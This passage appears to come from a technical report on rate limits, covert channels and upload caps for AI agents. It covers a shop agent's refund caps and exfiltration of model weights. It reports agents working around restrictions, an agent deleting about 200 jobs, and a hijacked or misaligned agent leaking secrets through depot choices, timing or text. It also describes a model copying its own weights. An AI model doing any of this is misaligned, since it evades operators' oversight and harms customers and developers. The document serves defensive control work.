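Tasks differ in length too. The median coding session in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) had 10 tool calls, but *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found a long tail of tasks that needed many more turns than usual. Most tool calls in such traces probably only read files or run tests, so they are little help in estimating how often refunds or deletions normally occur. An operator has to measure each action it wants to limit.

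Changing the model can make old measurements useless for setting a limit. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the same set of programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 took 12 turns on average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 21, GPT-5.2 Instant took 22, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 37 and Qwen3 235B took 63. *Continuum* (2025) recorded 100 programming runs, with a mean of 10.9 turns and a standard deviation of 2.1. An operator who had only those runs might set the limit three standard deviations above the mean, at 17 turns, which is below the average for four of the five models in *BAGEN*.

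Honest use also rises when something breaks. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes an agent at Anthropic that opens an investigation whenever a test job fails. One morning it opened far more than usual because a single infrastructure fault had made dozens of jobs fail. A limit would have done little harm there, since most of the investigations were duplicates. It would do more harm at the refund desk, where each claim in a surge comes from a different customer.

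### Different limits for different actions and places

Malhotra also describes an agent cleaning up computing jobs it had classified as unneeded. One step in its selection returned an empty result, which removed the filter, so the agent matched every job. It deleted about 200 of them in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers.

Afterwards, a neighbouring team limited deletions per hour, with a separate count for each kind of object and each namespace (a section of the computing cluster set aside for a person, team or project). People can override the limit in exceptional cases, but the override does not work inside an agent's session. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the agent after a few tens of deletions.

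That depends on whether the limit applies to each namespace separately or to all of them together. If the 200 jobs had been in 20 namespaces, ten in each, a limit of ten per namespace would have let the agent delete all of them. A limit per location therefore needs a second limit on the agent's total deletions across all locations.

Malhotra recommends giving an agent a larger allowance in its own namespace than in a shared one, because a mistake in its own namespace mostly destroys its own work. The shop could do the same with files.

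| Action | Agent's own folder | Shared folders |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit a file | 500 an hour | 40 an hour |
| Delete a file | 100 an hour | 2 an hour |

The agent could get around the limit on deleting shared files by moving them into its own folder and deleting them there at 100 an hour, so the enforcement point should count moving a file out of a shared folder as deleting it.

Malhotra's team also considers whether anyone would notice a mistake. Its agent may switch a disabled software test back on, because if doing so is a mistake, the test fails and an engineer sees it. Only a person may disable a test, since the bug it would have caught could then reach customers unnoticed. The harm bound from earlier supports the same rule, since an unnoticed mistake has a long response time and the same rate therefore allows more harm. At the shop, refunds need a tighter limit than refusals,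 because a customer who is wrongly denied a refund will complain, but one who receives too much may keep quiet.

### Limits that learn from recent use

A growing shop will eventually outgrow a fixed limit, so it might let the limit follow recent use. Suppose the software sets the daily refund limit every Monday to 1.5 times the previous week's daily average. Honest customers account for 40 refunds a day, so the limit starts at 60. A thief adds 20 false refunds a day, which raises the average to 60 and the next week's limit to 90. If the thief keeps using up the rest of the limit each day, the limit reaches about 2,300 a day in the tenth week without the enforcement point ever refusing a refund.

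A more cautious thief could increase the number of refunds by 5% a week. Refunds would never exceed 70% of the limit, but after a year they would reach about 500 a day. This gradual loosening of the limit is called drift.

A limit based on a high percentile can move even faster. Ninety days contain 2,160 hours, so only two of them lie above the 99.9th percentile. If the software calculates the percentile from every change the agent requests, an attacker can raise it to 500 by making the agent request 500 address changes in each of just three hours, even if the enforcement point refuses nearly all of them. Counting only admitted changes prevents this, but then the percentile can't rise above the old limit, even when legitimate business grows.

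The simplest remedy is to let software lower the limit but require a person to approve any increase it proposes. That person needs to compare the proposed increase with a figure the agent can't influence. If the warehouse receives 40 returned parcels a day, nobody should approve 2,300 refunds. Comparing use with the same month last year, instead of last week, also makes slow growth easier to see.

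### What tight limits cost

Liu and colleagues measured how much less work agents complete when their tool calls are limited. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 114 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, and Gemini 3 Flash on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified test. In one of the two conditions they compared, software called Budget Tracker showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained after each call, along with brief advice on using them.

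| Task | Calls allowed | Success without the tracker | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% |
| Customer service | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% |
| Customer service | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Software repair | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| Software repair | 60 | 53.2% | Not tested |
| Software repair | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% |

Without the tracker, the customer-service agent averaged 6.6 calls when its limit was well above what it needed. It performed no worse with a limit of 30 than with a limit of 50, but 11 percentage points worse with a limit of 10, even though 10 is above its average.

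The software agent lost much more when Liu and colleagues lowered its limit from 70 calls to 50. It made only 14% fewer calls, but its success rate fell from 63.0% to 36.8%. It seems that an agent, like a programmer, can do most of the work of a repair and still fix nothing if it has to stop just before the end. The lower limit reduced the model's cost per task from 21.6 cents to 18.5 cents, but raised the cost per problem solved from about 34 cents to about 50 cents.

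Limits on running time involve a similar tradeoff. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, built agents that look for security flaws. One of their scans normally took under an hour but once ran for six, because a tool kept investigating a single parameter and had no instruction to stop. Most runs of such tools end quickly, but a few go on almost indefinitely.

Noumi and colleagues model this by supposing that the chance that a tool is still running after x minutes is (m/x)^α, where m is the shortest possible run and α describes how quickly long runs become rare. The chance that it finishes in the next minute is then about α/x, which shrinks as the run gets longer. If a finished run is worth v and each minute costs c, waiting another minute is worthwhile while vα/x is greater than c. The best time limit is therefore

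αv/c.

Suppose a finished run is worth as much as 60 minutes of running time, the shortest run takes 2 minutes, and α is 0.5. The best limit is then 30 minutes, and about 74% of runs finish within it. Compared with that limit, a 10-minute limit loses the operator the equivalent of 4.8 minutes of running time per run, while a 50-minute limit loses 1.0. Noumi and colleagues conclude that an operator who is unsure should choose a longer limit.

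That advice assumes that the only downside of waiting is the extra running time. If each extra minute also gives a hijacked agent more time to do damage, c should include the expected damage. If this doubles c, the best limit falls to 15 minutes. These results come from the model, not from measured runs, so an operator would still need to estimate α from its own records.

### Agents' estimates of what they need

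An agent that knew it was going to run out of budget could ask for help early or leave its work tidy. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents can tell when this will happen. They recorded runs without an enforced budget on box-pushing puzzles, web research, programming and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to successive steps and asked the same model how much more budget it would need, or whether it could no longer succeed.

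In all four settings, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Models that completed more tasks were only slightly better at judging whether a task was still feasible (a correlation of about 0.35). On runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. A warning at 80% of the limit, as *SPOQ* recommends, would therefore arrive at about the time the models begin to notice the problem themselves, while a warning at 50% would give them new information.

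Although these judgements come late, stopping each run the first time the model called it impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered overall success by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also wrongly called runs impossible most often, in 6.6% of the checks during runs that later succeeded. Opus 4.7 would have saved the least, and it made this mistake in 2.2% of those checks.

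These were answers to questions about recorded runs, so they can't show how a working agent would behave once it expected to fail. Training may fix part of the problem. In the puzzles, a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples, though it remained poor at estimating how much more of the budget it would need to finish. For now, an operator shouldn't extend a budget just because the agent reports that it is nearly finished, especially if an attacker might be writing the report.

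### After a refusal

In October 2026, Anthropic described cases from its tests and internal use in which Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not state how many incidents it found, or in what share of runs. Anthropic was also searching for unintended behaviour, so its cases would not include agents that met a restriction and stopped. The cases show that agents sometimes treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the job, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

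A cap can look like the same sort of obstacle. If the shop's agent reaches its refund limit while a customer is still waiting, it might offer store credit, a voucher or a free replacement, none of which counts as a refund. This can happen without an attacker, and it may look like good service to the agent. The shop's value limit should therefore cover everything the agent can give away.

The wording of the refusal may matter as well. Agents often retry after errors, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* finds that shell commands, file edits and file reads are among the tools that most often set off retries. If a refusal looks like a temporary fault, it makes sense for the agent to retry, and one that used up its daily limit at noon could keep trying until midnight. The message could instead give the limit, when more allowance arrives, and the person to ask. The system Malhotra describes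 returns the relevant count with each rejection, and an agent that needs more deletions than it is allowed can ask a person to run the command. This is a reasonable guess, since no study here has compared different refusal messages.

The enforcement point should record what the agent tries after a refusal. A single refused refund on a busy day is little reason to halt the agent, but there is much more reason if the agent then tries to reach the payment company directly, even though this involves only two requests.

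### Stopping halfway through a task

Refusing an agent's action in the middle of a task can itself cause harm. For example, to exchange a faulty kettle, the agent might have to cancel the original order, send a replacement and refund a price difference. If it reaches its limit after the first step, the customer is left without a replacement or a refund, which is worse than if the agent had never started.

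The enforcement point can avoid this by reserving allowance for all three actions before the agent begins, and blocking the exchange if fewer than three remain. It then returns any unused allowance. This works when the number of steps is known in advance, which is true of an exchange but usually not of a software repair.

For open-ended work, the operator can hold back part of the budget for finishing up. Noumi and colleagues recommend reserving 5–10% of a session's budget for reporting, and marking any part of the job that the limit cut short. If a security scan runs out of time after checking half of a website and then reports no flaws, it could be worse than no scan, because the owner will think the other half is safe.

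Undoing work takes a much larger reserve than reporting it. If each change takes one action to reverse, an agent with 60 actions can make at most 30 changes and still be able to undo them all. The agent would need a smaller reserve if it prepared its changes in a draft and applied them in a single step, because stopping early would leave the original untouched. This isn't possible for refunds or emails, which take effect one at a time.

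The reserve has to come out of the existing limit, or it gives an attacker extra actions. It also has to be restricted to clean-up, or a hijacked agent will use it for six more false refunds. Even clean-up can do damage, since the agent that deleted 200 jobs at Anthropic was tidying up. The enforcement point could use its log to let the agent reverse only changes made as part of the current task. An operator who suspects that an attacker controls the agent should halt it at once and leave the clean-up to a person.

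### Showing the agent its budget

Liu and colleagues' results are a good reason to tell an agent how many calls it has left. With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised success on software repair by 18.6 percentage points. The agent did slightly better with the tracker and 50 calls than with 60 calls and no tracker (55.4% against 53.2%). The tracker therefore also helps security, because an operator could lower the limit from 60 calls to 50, leaving an attacker with fewer actions, without losing useful work.

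The number alone may not explain all of the improvement, because the tracker also gave advice. In the customer-service test with 50 calls allowed, the agents used fewer than seven on average, so they had little risk of running out. Their success rate still rose from 59.0% to 63.2%, which might be due to the advice or to chance.

A thief or a misaligned agent that knows the limit could stay just below it. Hiding the limit does little to prevent this if the enforcement point only denies excess requests, because the agent can count how many go through before the first refusal. Secrecy is more useful when exceeding the limit halts the agent and brings in a reviewer, since testing the limit then ends the attack. Even so, the operator should choose a limit that it could tolerate an attacker knowing.

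An agent that knows its budget might also behave differently as it nears the limit. With nothing left to lose, it may take risks it would have avoided earlier, as some agents did in the Hugging Face break-in, although one incident can't show how common this is.

The tracker's message encourages the agent to make the best use of its resources, and on software repair with 70 calls allowed, agents with the tracker made slightly more calls than agents without it (55.1 against 53.6). That's fine for tool calls, which are a means of getting the work done, but it would be a bad way to present a refund budget. An agent that sees it has $1,900 of refunds left today might become more generous, or tell a customer who asks. The shop could show the agent its remaining calls and time, and mention the refund limit only when a request exceeds it.

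Thresholds that only alert staff should stay hidden from the agent, because it doesn't need to know them to do its work. If the shop alerts a bookkeeper at 50 refunds a day and refuses any after 60, a thief who knows only about the limit of 60 will probably set off the alert while trying to stay within that limit.

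## How much information permitted actions can carry

An agent that cannot send out a file can still reveal what the file contains through the choices it makes. Suppose the shop's agent assigns each returned parcel to one of 16 depots, and a thief who has hijacked the agent has an accomplice at the courier company. The accomplice sees which depot the agent picks each time and can read the sequence as a code. Every assignment is permitted and looks ordinary, so neither permissions nor a content filter would stop the leak. A cap on assignments limits how fast the information gets out, and information theory can express that limit in bits.

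### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it won't pass the data to the program's owner. A leak usually leaves the customer no evidence, whereas a program that gives wrong answers at least leaves the answers themselves.

Cutting the program off from every other program would solve the problem, but Lampson considered this impractical, since even a routine request to the operating system can leak data. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing to a file that the owner can read, but others are harder to spot. For example, the owner has to receive a bill for the program's work, and the program could encode information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill reduces this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". A program can also leak data by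 varying how heavily it loads the computer, because another program can detect the changes in speed.

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for routes like the last one, which nobody designed to carry information. According to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, the term later came to cover storage and timing channels, while hiding a message in permitted content, such as the bill, became known as information hiding. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) define a storage channel as one where the receiver gets different responses that all take the same time, and a timing channel as one where the response is always the same but the delay varies. The agent's choice of depot is a storage channel. If there were only one depot and the accomplice watched when each assignment arrived, that would be a timing channel.

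Lampson's strictest practical remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program puts into such channels. The customer could work out the bill from published prices, for instance, and the program could only accept or refuse it. The shop could do the same by having a separate program assign depots by postcode. Lampson also suggested a less demanding approach for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting the channel's capacity.

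### Capacity in bits

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably over a long time. Moskowitz and Kang give it as

C = max [ I(X;Y) / E(T) ].

Here X is the agent's choice, Y is what the observer sees, and E(T) is the average time that one choice takes. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the number of bits the observer learns about X from seeing Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

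The entropy H(X) measures how uncertain the observer is about the choice before seeing Y. It equals −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each choice. With 16 equally likely depots, the entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the agent always picked the same depot, the entropy would be zero. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after the observer sees Y. An accomplice who sees every assignment clearly has no uncertainty left and so learns all 4 bits.

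The formula takes a maximum because the agent can decide how often to make each choice. Suppose it can respond after either one minute or two. If it uses the two delays equally often, it sends one bit every 1.5 minutes on average, or 0.667 bits a minute. If it uses the shorter delay 62% of the time, it sends slightly less information per response but responds more often, and the rate rises to 0.694 bits a minute. A result in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) implies that this is the channel's capacity. Even if the agent could wait any whole number of minutes, it could not exceed one bit a minute.

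Moskowitz and Kang use the formula to derive two ways to lower capacity. The operator can slow the channel, which increases E(T). If every choice takes twice as long, capacity halves. The operator can also add noise, which increases H(X|Y). Suppose the agent makes a yes-or-no choice and the enforcement point reverses 11% of the choices at random. An observer would read each choice correctly 89% of the time, but capacity would fall from one bit per choice to half a bit, because the agent has to repeat itself to correct the errors.

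Noise alone does not close a channel because, as Lampson pointed out, a suitable code can get information through reliably if the program has any effect on the system, however small. Noise also has to be unpredictable to the observer to hide anything. Millen's 1987 paper *Covert Channel Capacity*, which connected Shannon's theory of communication to models of computer security, gives the example of a switch that three users can flip. If the third user is equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times, the second user learns nothing about what the first did by looking at the switch. But if the second user knows what the third did, the channel carries a full bit each time.

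Reducing the number of choices reduces the information each action can carry, but by a smaller proportion. If the shop cut its depots from 16 to four, each assignment would still carry 2 bits, down from 4.

### Ten actions an hour

Suppose the shop limits its agent to 10 depot assignments an hour. At 4 bits each, they can carry up to 40 bits an hour.

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 40 bits an hour |
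|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 6.4 hours |
| One customer record | 2 kilobytes | 17 days |
| The customer database | 200 megabytes | 4,600 years |
| A large archive | 1 terabyte | 23 million years |

The limit therefore makes it practically impossible to steal the database this way, but a key would get out within a working day.

The way the cap is implemented can make the leak faster. If the shop uses its usual token bucket, which holds 20 tokens and gains 10 an hour, the agent can make 20 assignments immediately. It can then reveal at most 4 × (20 + 10t) bits in t hours, so it could leak the key in as little as 4.4 hours.

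The timing of assignments can also carry information. Suppose the agent makes at most one assignment a minute, and the accomplice can see the minute in which it makes each one. There are about 75 billion ways to spread ten assignments over an hour, so the choice of minutes carries about as much information as the choice of depots. Together they carry roughly 76 bits an hour, almost double what the choice of depots carries alone.

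The shop can remove most of this extra capacity by releasing assignments only at fixed six-minute intervals. In each interval, the accomplice then sees either an assignment to one of 16 depots or no assignment. With 17 possibilities per interval, ten intervals carry at most 10 × log₂ 17, or about 41 bits.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent's tool calls. A gate compares each call with a declared list of capabilities and denies any call that isn't covered by the list. If the list has |D| entries, the gate has |D| + 1 possible outcomes, including denial, so each call carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. For ten capabilities, that is about 3.5 bits.

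### What free text adds

Metere's bound counts only which capability the agent uses. If the capability is sending a message and the gate passes the text on unchanged, the text can carry far more than 3.5 bits.

The shop's agent sends messages that average 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits. One message can carry as much information as a thousand depot assignments, which would take the agent 100 hours to make under its rate limit. A 256-bit key fits in 43 characters if the agent writes it in letters, digits and two symbols. The shop's limit of 1 megabyte of outgoing text a day would slow the theft of the database but still allow more than 23,000 keys a day. A filter might detect 43 random characters, but an agent can also hide information in ordinary-looking prose, which requires other defences.

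The shop can reduce how much information the agent's messages can carry by replacing free text with templates. Suppose software fills in the customer's name and order number from the shop's own records, and the agent chooses only one of eight reasons and one of four delivery times. Each message then has 32 possible versions and can carry 5 bits. The day's 1,200 messages can carry 6,000 bits, compared with 4.8 million if the agent writes 600 kilobytes of free text.

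An accomplice posing as a customer would see only a few of those messages. At three messages per conversation, each conversation reveals 15 bits, so the accomplice would need 18 conversations to get the key. The shop can slow the leak further by limiting how many conversations one person can open. The disadvantage of templates is that the agent can no longer answer unusual questions and has to pass them to a human.

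### The Orange Book thresholds

The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's criteria for secure computers, became a department standard in 1985. Its section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* gives three rates at which a covert channel might carry information.

| Rate | Guidance | Bytes a day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | Too high for a "secure" system | 1,080,000 | 2.6 seconds |
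| 1 bit a second | Acceptable in most settings if below this | 10,800 | 4.3 minutes |
| 0.1 bits a second | The system should be able to audit channels above this | 1,080 | 43 minutes |

The highest figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if secrets could leave it as fast as a terminal normally printed text. The guideline accepted rates below 1 bit a second because slowing a channel further could be expensive and degrade the system for legitimate users.

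The figures had little other basis. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) acknowledges that the two lower thresholds "are not justified based on any specific policy". It argues that the right limit depends on what the system protects.

In one example, a computer processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images, each about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits a second would leak an image about every 200 seconds. In an hour, it would leak 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would probably notice a leak that lasted that long. The guide describes this threat as negligible, although the channel's rate is 100 times the rate the Orange Book calls high.

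In the other example, the computer generates 64-bit encryption keys that remain in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in under 11 minutes, leaving the thief most of the eight hours to use it. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second, so that a key would expire before the thief had all of it.

The shop's depot assignments carry 40 bits an hour, or 0.011 bits a second. This is a ninth of the Orange Book's auditing threshold, but more than five times the limit the guide suggests for those keys. Shortening a key's life can therefore protect it as much as tightening a cap.

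The guide also warns that the capacities of channels used in parallel add up, which the Orange Book did not require anyone to consider. If a thief controlled all 30 of the shop's agents and could see every assignment, each agent could send a different part of the same key. Together they would send 1,200 bits an hour and leak the whole key in 13 minutes.

### A cap as a covert channel

A shared cap can itself become a storage channel. Millen recalls learning about covert channels in a meeting at MITRE, a US research organisation, where the team was designing a secure operating system. Millen had just finished proving that the system satisfied its formal security model when the designer explained that a program with access to secrets could use up the disk quota, and a program without access could detect that the quota was full.

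The shop's system-wide refund bucket has the same weakness. If an agent that reads confidential records emptied the bucket, an agent that deals with outsiders would have its refunds refused. The second agent could learn something from each refusal, even if the two agents weren't allowed to communicate.

Separate budgets would remove this channel, but they leave more allowance unused. The National Computer Security Center suggests a less wasteful defence against channels that work by exhausting a shared resource, in which the system adds a delay only when it returns an error. Honest programs rarely exhaust the resource, so they rarely wait, but a program that uses the errors as signals waits repeatedly. The shop could also delay refusals from the shared bucket, although honest agents would have to wait too on a day when a faulty product had emptied it.

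### Short secrets and zero capacity

Capacity measures a channel's average rate over a very long time, so it is a poor guide to how easily the channel can leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang demonstrate this with a channel that sends every bit without error but takes twice as long for each bit as for the one before. The first bit takes one tick, the second two, and the third four. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick. The rate approaches zero as n grows, which makes the capacity zero, even though the channel delivers 4 bits in the first 15 ticks.

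If a tick is one second, sending 16 bits takes about 18 hours and sending 32 bits takes 136 years. The channel is too slow to steal a database, but it can leak a four-digit PIN, which needs 14 bits, in about four and a half hours.

Action budgets have the same property. Suppose the shop gives its agent a budget of 64 depot assignments that never refills. The agent can reveal at most 256 bits however long it runs, so its average rate falls towards zero and the channel has zero capacity, even though 256 bits is enough to reveal a whole key. A token bucket's initial burst happens only once, so it also has no effect on capacity, but at the shop it lets the agent reveal 80 bits at the start.

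Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose using a small message criterion alongside capacity. The operator specifies the length of message that may leak, how quickly, and how accurately. The shop might decide, for example, that nobody should be able to leak 20 bits within a day with 90% of them correct.

Accuracy matters because a copy of a secret with some errors may still be valuable. Suppose a thief receives a 256-bit key with five wrong bits and doesn't know which ones they are. If the thief has some way to test each guess, a computer can try all of the roughly 8.8 billion possible sets of five bits fairly quickly. A leak that is 98% accurate is then almost as bad as a perfect one. The shop can use the criterion as a target, but a cap alone is usually not enough to protect secrets this short.

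### Noise and waiting time

Adding noise usually slows honest users down. Moskowitz and Kang calculate the slowdown for a database that keeps copies of the same data at several security levels. A user at the lowest level can change an entry only if everyone who holds a higher copy agrees. That user sees only whether the change went through, but a holder of a higher copy can still send them a signal by agreeing or refusing.

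The system can obscure this signal by making users refuse at random. If each user refuses with probability p and there are 13 users besides the two conspirators, the model gives these results.

| Chance that each user refuses | Capacity in bits per attempt | Average attempts an honest user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Cutting the capacity to 3% of its original value makes honest users wait 28 times as long, because the random refusals that hide a signal also block legitimate changes.

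Kang and Moskowitz designed a device called the Pump to reduce this cost. It passes messages from a less secure system, Low, to a more secure one, High. Low needs an acknowledgement of each message, or it can't tell whether the message arrived. But if High controls when the acknowledgement comes back, it can send secrets to Low by varying the delay. The Pump sits between them and works as follows:

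1. Low sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
2. The Pump sends Low an acknowledgement after a random delay. The average delay follows the average time High has recently taken to acknowledge messages.
3. The Pump passes the message to High and deletes it once High acknowledges it.

When nobody is cheating, the Pump slows Low to about the speed at which High can accept messages, which Low would have to match eventually anyway. If High stalls to signal, its average time rises and the Pump delays later acknowledgements too, so High loses time with every signal. The random delays also have no fixed maximum, because otherwise High could wait longer than the maximum and Low could tell that the delay was deliberate.

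Kang and Moskowitz estimate that a buffer of n messages reduces the worst-case bound on capacity to 1/n of what it would be without the Pump. If the fastest acknowledgement takes a hundredth of a second, the bound is 100 bits a second without the Pump and 1 bit a second with a buffer of 100 messages. These are the Orange Book's highest and middle thresholds. Kang and Moskowitz base the estimate on three ways to cheat. They argue for the bound on one of these without analysing it fully, and they expect but do not prove that combining the three would gain little.

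The Pump suits a link that returns only acknowledgements. The shop could use one between a public complaint form and an agent that reads confidential records, if customers only needed to know that their complaint had arrived. If the agent writes a reply, the text can carry far more information than the timing, and the Pump does not restrict the text.

### Pacing and padding an agent's messages

An agent can leak information through its actions even if nobody has tampered with it. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) examined how four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, search and read the web. The private details of a task influence which pages an agent visits next, so someone who can watch its requests can infer some of those details. A rate limit does little to prevent this, because the agent needs to make those requests to do its job.

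*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that restricts what an observer can learn from the agents' output. The system limits the rate of outgoing requests, holds them for release in fixed time windows, pads messages to fixed sizes, and makes sensitive output follow fixed templates. The researchers present a design without measurements, and accept that it can reduce covert channels but not eliminate them.

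Metere (2026) measured such defences in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. The monitor checks and rewrites an agent's messages before they leave. To test it, Metere built programs that hide random bits in messages and others that try to recover them afterwards, and calculated the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits.

| Defence | Reduction in capacity |
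|---|---|
| Default settings, average for text channels | 60.2% |
| All text defences enforced, average for text channels | 100% |
| Timing: rounding send times to a fixed grid | About 80% |
| Timing: releasing messages at a fixed pace | 100% |

The default settings change only what a reader wouldn't notice, such as invisible characters and the order of fields in structured data. They left four of the tested channels fully open, although the monitor flagged every attempt to use them. Metere chose these defaults because stricter defences can damage legitimate messages, and recommends that operators log what those defences would do before enforcing them.

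Full enforcement reduced measured capacity to zero, but only for the methods Metere thought to test, with 20 trials of each. Metere also developed the monitor. An attacker who knows how the monitor works may find another method. Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by deciding whether to send a message at all.

This last problem recurs each time the agent can send a message. Suppose the shop releases one message every ten seconds. A customer waits about five seconds longer on average, or more if there is a queue. The agent can no longer signal through small differences in timing, but an observer can still see whether each slot contains a message. That reveals up to one bit every ten seconds, or 1,080 bytes a day, which equals the Orange Book's lowest threshold. Metere's test of fixed pacing doesn't rule this out, because Metere assumed an agent that sends fast enough to fill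 every slot.

The shop could fill the empty slots with dummy messages, an option in Metere's monitor. On an encrypted link, an outsider can't tell them from real ones. Dummy messages don't work against an accomplice who receives the messages, though. The shop can also hardly send its customers thousands of meaningless messages a day.

Message length is easier to control. If a message can be anywhere from 1 to 500 characters long, its length alone can carry up to 9 bits. Padding every message to the next multiple of 100 characters leaves five possible lengths, which can carry about 2.3 bits. If every message is padded to 500 characters, its length carries no information.

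Random padding is much weaker. *Whisper Leak* (2025) tested it against an eavesdropper who sees only the size and timing of traffic from a language model. Random padding lowered the eavesdropper's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means perfect identification, and inserting dummy packets at random times lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. The test used traffic that was particularly hard to protect, so these defences might do better elsewhere. But the models in the test weren't trying to leak anything, and an agent trying to leak information could repeat its signal until the noise averaged out.

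Metere's monitor also limits how much hidden data can get past its other defences. It estimates how many hidden bits each message could carry and deducts them from a token bucket for that destination. When the bucket is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the shop allowed 64 bits at first and 16 more each day, a 256-bit key would take 12 days to reach any one destination. This limit holds only if the estimates are high enough. Metere deliberately overestimates, so a harmless attachment full of random-looking data can use up the allowance and hold up later messages.

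## Upload limits that protect model weights

At 40 bits an hour, the shop's agent could leak an encryption key within a working day but would need millions of years to leak a terabyte. An AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are a secret of about that size. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, out of reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards. A developer can slow such a theft with an upload limit, a cap on how much data may leave the network or building that holds the weights.

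The limit works the same way whether the sender is a criminal group that has broken into the servers, a dishonest employee, or a misaligned model trying to copy itself to a computer its developer doesn't control.

### Large weights and short answers

The weights of the most capable models take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a research note from the AI safety organisation MIRI. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* uses an estimate of 6 trillion weights for a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, which would take up 6 terabytes at one byte per weight.

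Legitimate output is mostly text, which is tiny compared with model weights. A page of English takes up about 3 kilobytes, so 6 terabytes could hold about 2 billion pages. Much of the text a model handles also never has to leave the data center, because users send it in as part of their questions.

An upload limit should protect model weights well, because stealing them requires sending out far more data than answering any one legitimate request. But a developer may have 100 million users a day, and the limit has to be high enough for all of their answers combined.

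### Greenblatt's 2024 estimate

Ryan Greenblatt argued for upload limits in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. An attacker who controls every server in a data centre still can't send out more data than the building's network connections allow. If a model's legitimate output over its lifetime were smaller than its weights, the developer could cap total uploads below the size of the weights, so the full weights could never leave over the network.

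Greenblatt gave two reasons why output might be small enough. Developers who want the most capable model for their training budget use about 20 tokens of training text for each number in the model. And a company probably won't run its best model on more than 10 to 100 times as many tokens as it used in training, because a company expecting heavier use would do better to spend more on training. Greenblatt concluded that total output might be similar to the size of the model, and would probably be at most a few factors of ten larger.

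Greenblatt used GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, as the example, and assumed that GPT-4's weights were about 1 terabyte and that each generation would be ten times larger. GPT-6's weights would then be 100 terabytes. If GPT-6 wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens.

At about 2 bytes per token, those books would fill 1,600 terabytes, or 16 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt assumed, optimistically, that the developer could compress the text to a tenth of a bit per token, which would shrink the books to 10 terabytes. The argument therefore depends heavily on compression, even for a 100-terabyte model.

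Greenblatt guessed that there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody steals the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security. He put the chance that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful defence, even without that guarantee, at about 60%. He had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea, was not a security expert, and had not had specialists review the post.

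Greenblatt also expected the limits to work less well for a company's cheaper models. These have smaller weights, and customers use them much more.

### Output and weights in 2026

Rough estimates from 2026 put OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte of text a day. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A large developer may therefore send out as much data in a week as its best model's weights take up.

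This is much worse for the defender than the GPT-6 example. Output of 1 terabyte a day adds up to 365 terabytes in a year, about 60 times the size of a 6-terabyte model's weights. The developer would have to compress the output more than 60-fold to keep a year's total below the size of the weights.

A daily limit can still delay a thief. If the developer sets it at 2 terabytes to allow for busy days, a thief needs at least three days to send 6 terabytes. Using the entire limit would cut off every paying customer, which someone would presumably notice within minutes. A thief who used only the spare terabyte would need six days.

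The developer may also spread its customers over several data centres. With ten of them, each could have an upload limit of 0.2 terabytes a day. Stealing the weights through one data centre would then take 30 days, but a thief with access to all ten could send a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in three. In the same way, an attacker who takes over all 30 of the shop's agents can combine their budgets.

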